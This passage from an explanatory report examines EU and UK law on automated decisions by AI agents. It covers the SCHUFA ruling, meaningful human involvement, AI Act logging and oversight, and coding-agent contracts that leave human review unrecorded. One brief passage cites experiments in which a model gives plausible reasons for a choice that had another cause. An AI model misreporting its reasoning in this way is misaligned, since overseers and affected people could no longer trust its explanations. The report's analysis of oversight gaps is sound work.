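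The gap in protection is a good reason to require an explanation from SCHUFA, but lawmakers could have required one without calling the score a decision. The court had to apply the existing law, which grants a right to an explanation only when there is an automated decision.

A more serious difficulty for agent pipelines is that a high rate of agreement with a recommendation does not show whether people are deferring to it. Suppose one bank employee studies every application independently and agrees with an accurate score 97 times out of 100, while another copies the score without opening the file. Their records could look much the same. Similarly, a high approval rate for an agent's commands can reflect either good commands or inattention. The court did not have to distinguish independent agreement from deference, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that the score normally determined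 the result.

The test resembles the second view, which looks for the step that settled the outcome. A company could apply it by showing employees some cases with the recommendation reversed. If employees nearly always reverse their answers too, they are relying on the recommendation rather than the file. But the judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

### The refused refund under the same test

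If employees uphold nearly every "not eligible" report, the subagent's report has the same role as the score did for OQ, and the employee's click would not remove the case from Article 22. The click might also be insufficient to do so because an employee who sees only a customer's name and an amount has little to review. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than "a token review".

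The result depends partly on who runs the subagent. In OQ's case, one company produced the score and another issued the refusal. If the shop runs the whole pipeline, it has the order record and the subagent's instructions, so it can give the customer an explanation even if the subagent's report isn't treated as a separate decision. If an outside supplier runs the subagent and returns only "not eligible", the gap that worried the court reappears, and the supplier may have made an automated decision of its own.

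Article 22 may not apply, because it covers only decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing money that the customer is legally owed arguably has a legal effect. Refusing a goodwill refund on a cheap item probably has neither kind of effect. Article 22 is even less likely to cover the original mistake, because the customer received money and the rule exists to protect the customer.

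### What courts and regulators did next

The Court of Justice ruled on the subject again on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to Rijo, it held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to the competent authority or court instead of refusing to answer, as SCHUFA did. An Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

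"Actually applied" could be a demanding standard for an agent. The steering experiments described earlier show that a model can write plausible reasons for a choice that had another cause, so a company that passes on the model's stated reasons may not be explaining the procedure. A record of the data the subagent read and the rule the shop gave it would be a better basis for the explanation.

Two other cases from 2025 show that the duties can fall on different companies. In Austria, the credit agency KSV1870, which produced the score, was banned from scoring. In Hamburg, the data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros after its software refused credit card applications and the company did not adequately explain the refusals to the customers.

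The largest penalty came in October 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer reviews, and permanently removed some whose reviews stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment.

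The Dutch authority included temporary suspensions because drivers lost their income from Uber while suspended. An action can therefore need human involvement even if the company can reverse it. A pipeline that requires approval only for irreversible actions would carry out such suspensions without it.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

UK law now uses a different test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The test comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles that took full effect on 5 February 2026. The amended rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test and specify involvement "in the taking of the decision". The SCHUFA ruling does not bind UK courts, as it came after the UK left the EU.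 But the new law requires them to consider how far a decision was reached by profiling, so a reviewer's heavy reliance on a score still weighs against finding meaningful involvement.

The consequences of failing the test are milder in the UK than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, which describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A company may generally automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them make representations, offers human intervention and lets them contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

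A shop could therefore let software refuse refunds and have a person review only the refusals that customers contest. Because this review happens after the decision, the person can correct a refusal but may be too late to stop an action that can't be undone.

The ICO published its interpretation as a draft on 31 March 2026, in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A new body, the Information Commission, then took over the ICO's functions, as *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced on 30 September. The guidance was still not final on 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed it as forthcoming.

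According to Inside Privacy, the draft does not count designing the system as involvement in its decisions. The manager who set the shop's refund limit would therefore not count as the human involved, even though the limit affected every refund. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. This is stricter than checking whether somebody clicked a button, because a person who is entitled to refuse but lacks the facts has little influence over the decision.

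Organisations may often get this wrong, for example in recruitment. In a separate report from March 2026, the ICO found that many recruiters probably rely on solely automated decisions without recognising it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls tools that screen or rank candidates a textbook example of automated decision-making.

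### An agent that ranks job applicants

Suppose an agent ranks 200 applicants for a job, and a recruiter confirms a shortlist of 20. The table shows how the two tests would probably apply to the other 180.

| What the recruiter does | EU: is the ranking itself a decision? | UK: is there meaningful human involvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the top 20, after the software has rejected the rest | Yes | No |
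| Sees all 200 names but confirms the list without opening the applications | Probably | Probably not |
| Reads all the applications and often changes the list | Probably not | Yes |
| Reads all the applications and almost always agrees with the list | Unclear | Probably |

In the first row, the recruiter may interview the top 20 applicants very carefully, but that doesn't help the other 180. The ranking was preparation for a person's later decision about the 20, but it was itself the decision to reject the 180. A single step in a run can therefore have a different legal status for different people, and a company will miss this if it tests only how carefully its recruiters treat the shortlist.

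The last row is the hard case because the outcome follows the ranking almost every time, as it did with OQ's score, but the recruiter may have reached the same view independently. Notes the recruiter wrote on rejected candidates before seeing the ranking would be good evidence of that, but a log containing only the final confirmation would not.

If an outside company runs the ranking agent, the EU test may also make that company responsible for an automated decision. It would then need a legal basis for the ranking and have to be able to explain it to applicants it has never dealt with.

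### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act regulates the system instead of looking for a decision in a particular run. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Three articles bear on the deciding step:

- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace how it operated.
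- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it.
- **Article 26** applies to the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

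The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

SCHUFA argued that its work was only preparatory. The Act exempts some systems on similar grounds, because they only prepare for a human assessment, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. An agent that ranks applicants by their likely performance would therefore remain high-risk even if a recruiter made every final choice.

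These rules probably don't cover the refund pipeline, since ordinary customer refunds are not among the listed uses. They generally don't cover coding agents either. For most of the incidents in the previous section, any duty to log or supervise would have to come from another law, a contract or the company's own policy.

### What coding agents' terms ask of their users

Contracts do assign such duties. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared what the makers of coding agents say in their contracts with what their products do. They collected 121 items, including documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a code change through nine events, from assigning the task to releasing the finished software. At each event, they noted who may act, who acted, who must check, who bears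 the consequences, and what record remains.

The contracts generally make the user responsible for the agent's output. But Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documentation that records whether the user did the checking the terms require. GitHub's audit log, for instance, records that somebody submitted a review but not whether the review approved the change.

Cursor is the clearest case. Its terms make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions, but according to its documentation, the product can evaluate a change itself and record an approval. A person sets a risk threshold once, and the software approves changes below it. An investigator who later finds the approval could easily mistake it for evidence that the user checked the change.

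The four products differ in what they require for merging a change, that is, adding it to the main version of the code. Two require a person to act. One of these bars the agent from merging its own change, and the other, when running in auto mode, requires a person to retry the operation. The third lets an agent approve low-risk changes, and the fourth only advises a human check.

Farrag and Saber separate two properties that people often treat as one: whether the software enforces a check and whether a person performs it. Software can enforce a check that involves no person, and people may be expected to review a step even though the software doesn't require it. A company that sees "approval required" in a product's settings still has to find out who or what gives the approval.

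The study covers only published documents, so it cannot show how carefully people review code or how often the missing records cause trouble. Its claims that something is missing also need caution. After the first version appeared in August 2026, other readers tested eight such claims for the September version, refuting five and materially qualifying a sixth. The September version still includes the claim that nothing records whether users perform their duty, which a single overlooked page could disprove.

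Part of this gap predates coding agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14 per cent of which concerned defects. Approvals there never proved that anyone had looked for mistakes. An agent that approves changes widens the gap, because there may be no human reviewer to ask.

### Who answers when nobody finds the step

The provider terms make the user responsible for the agent's output as a whole, without identifying a deciding step. The user answers for a faulty change whether the fault came from the plan, a misread file or the final edit. An investigator can therefore tell who is responsible under the contract without rerunning anything. But the terms settle responsibility only between the provider and the user. Anyone else harmed by the fault never agreed to them, and other laws may limit what the terms can exclude.

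Similarly, the GDPR makes the organisation that determines why and how personal data is processed responsible for that processing, and requires it to demonstrate compliance. The ICO states in *AdTech 3.0* that an organisation cannot transfer this responsibility by letting an agent handle the work. Richard Nevinson, an ICO official, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

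The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI took the same position, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. The report is weaker authority because the ICO's *Next steps* describes it as early thinking about speculative developments and warns against reading it as guidance.

In the refused refund example, the shop would answer for its handling of the customer's data even if nobody found out whether the subagent had misread the date or the record was wrong. It could not avoid this by blaming the supplier's model. It also would not have to show that the employee made the decision, which matters because an organisation that needs someone to blame may turn that employee into a moral crumple zone.

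Identifying the decision does not settle who has to pay compensation for it. In SCHUFA, the court held that a score can be a decision, but it did not award OQ compensation or find that the bank should have lent her the money. Those questions would depend on further facts, such as whether the score was wrong and what loss followed.

The two questions are hardest to separate when several companies run parts of one pipeline. If a supplier runs the ranking agent, its duties to a rejected applicant may depend on whether the ranking counts as a decision. The employer also needs enough information from the supplier to explain the result. The ICO advises organisations to obtain evidence about a supplier's data and controls instead of relying on contractual assurances alone.

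Regulators are still working out what that evidence should be. The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes the call as a first indication of where binding expectations may develop. It contains 30 requests, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). One is about what developers should tell the companies that use their agents, so that each knows its legal role. Another is about how logs can support lawful decisions that take place in several stages.
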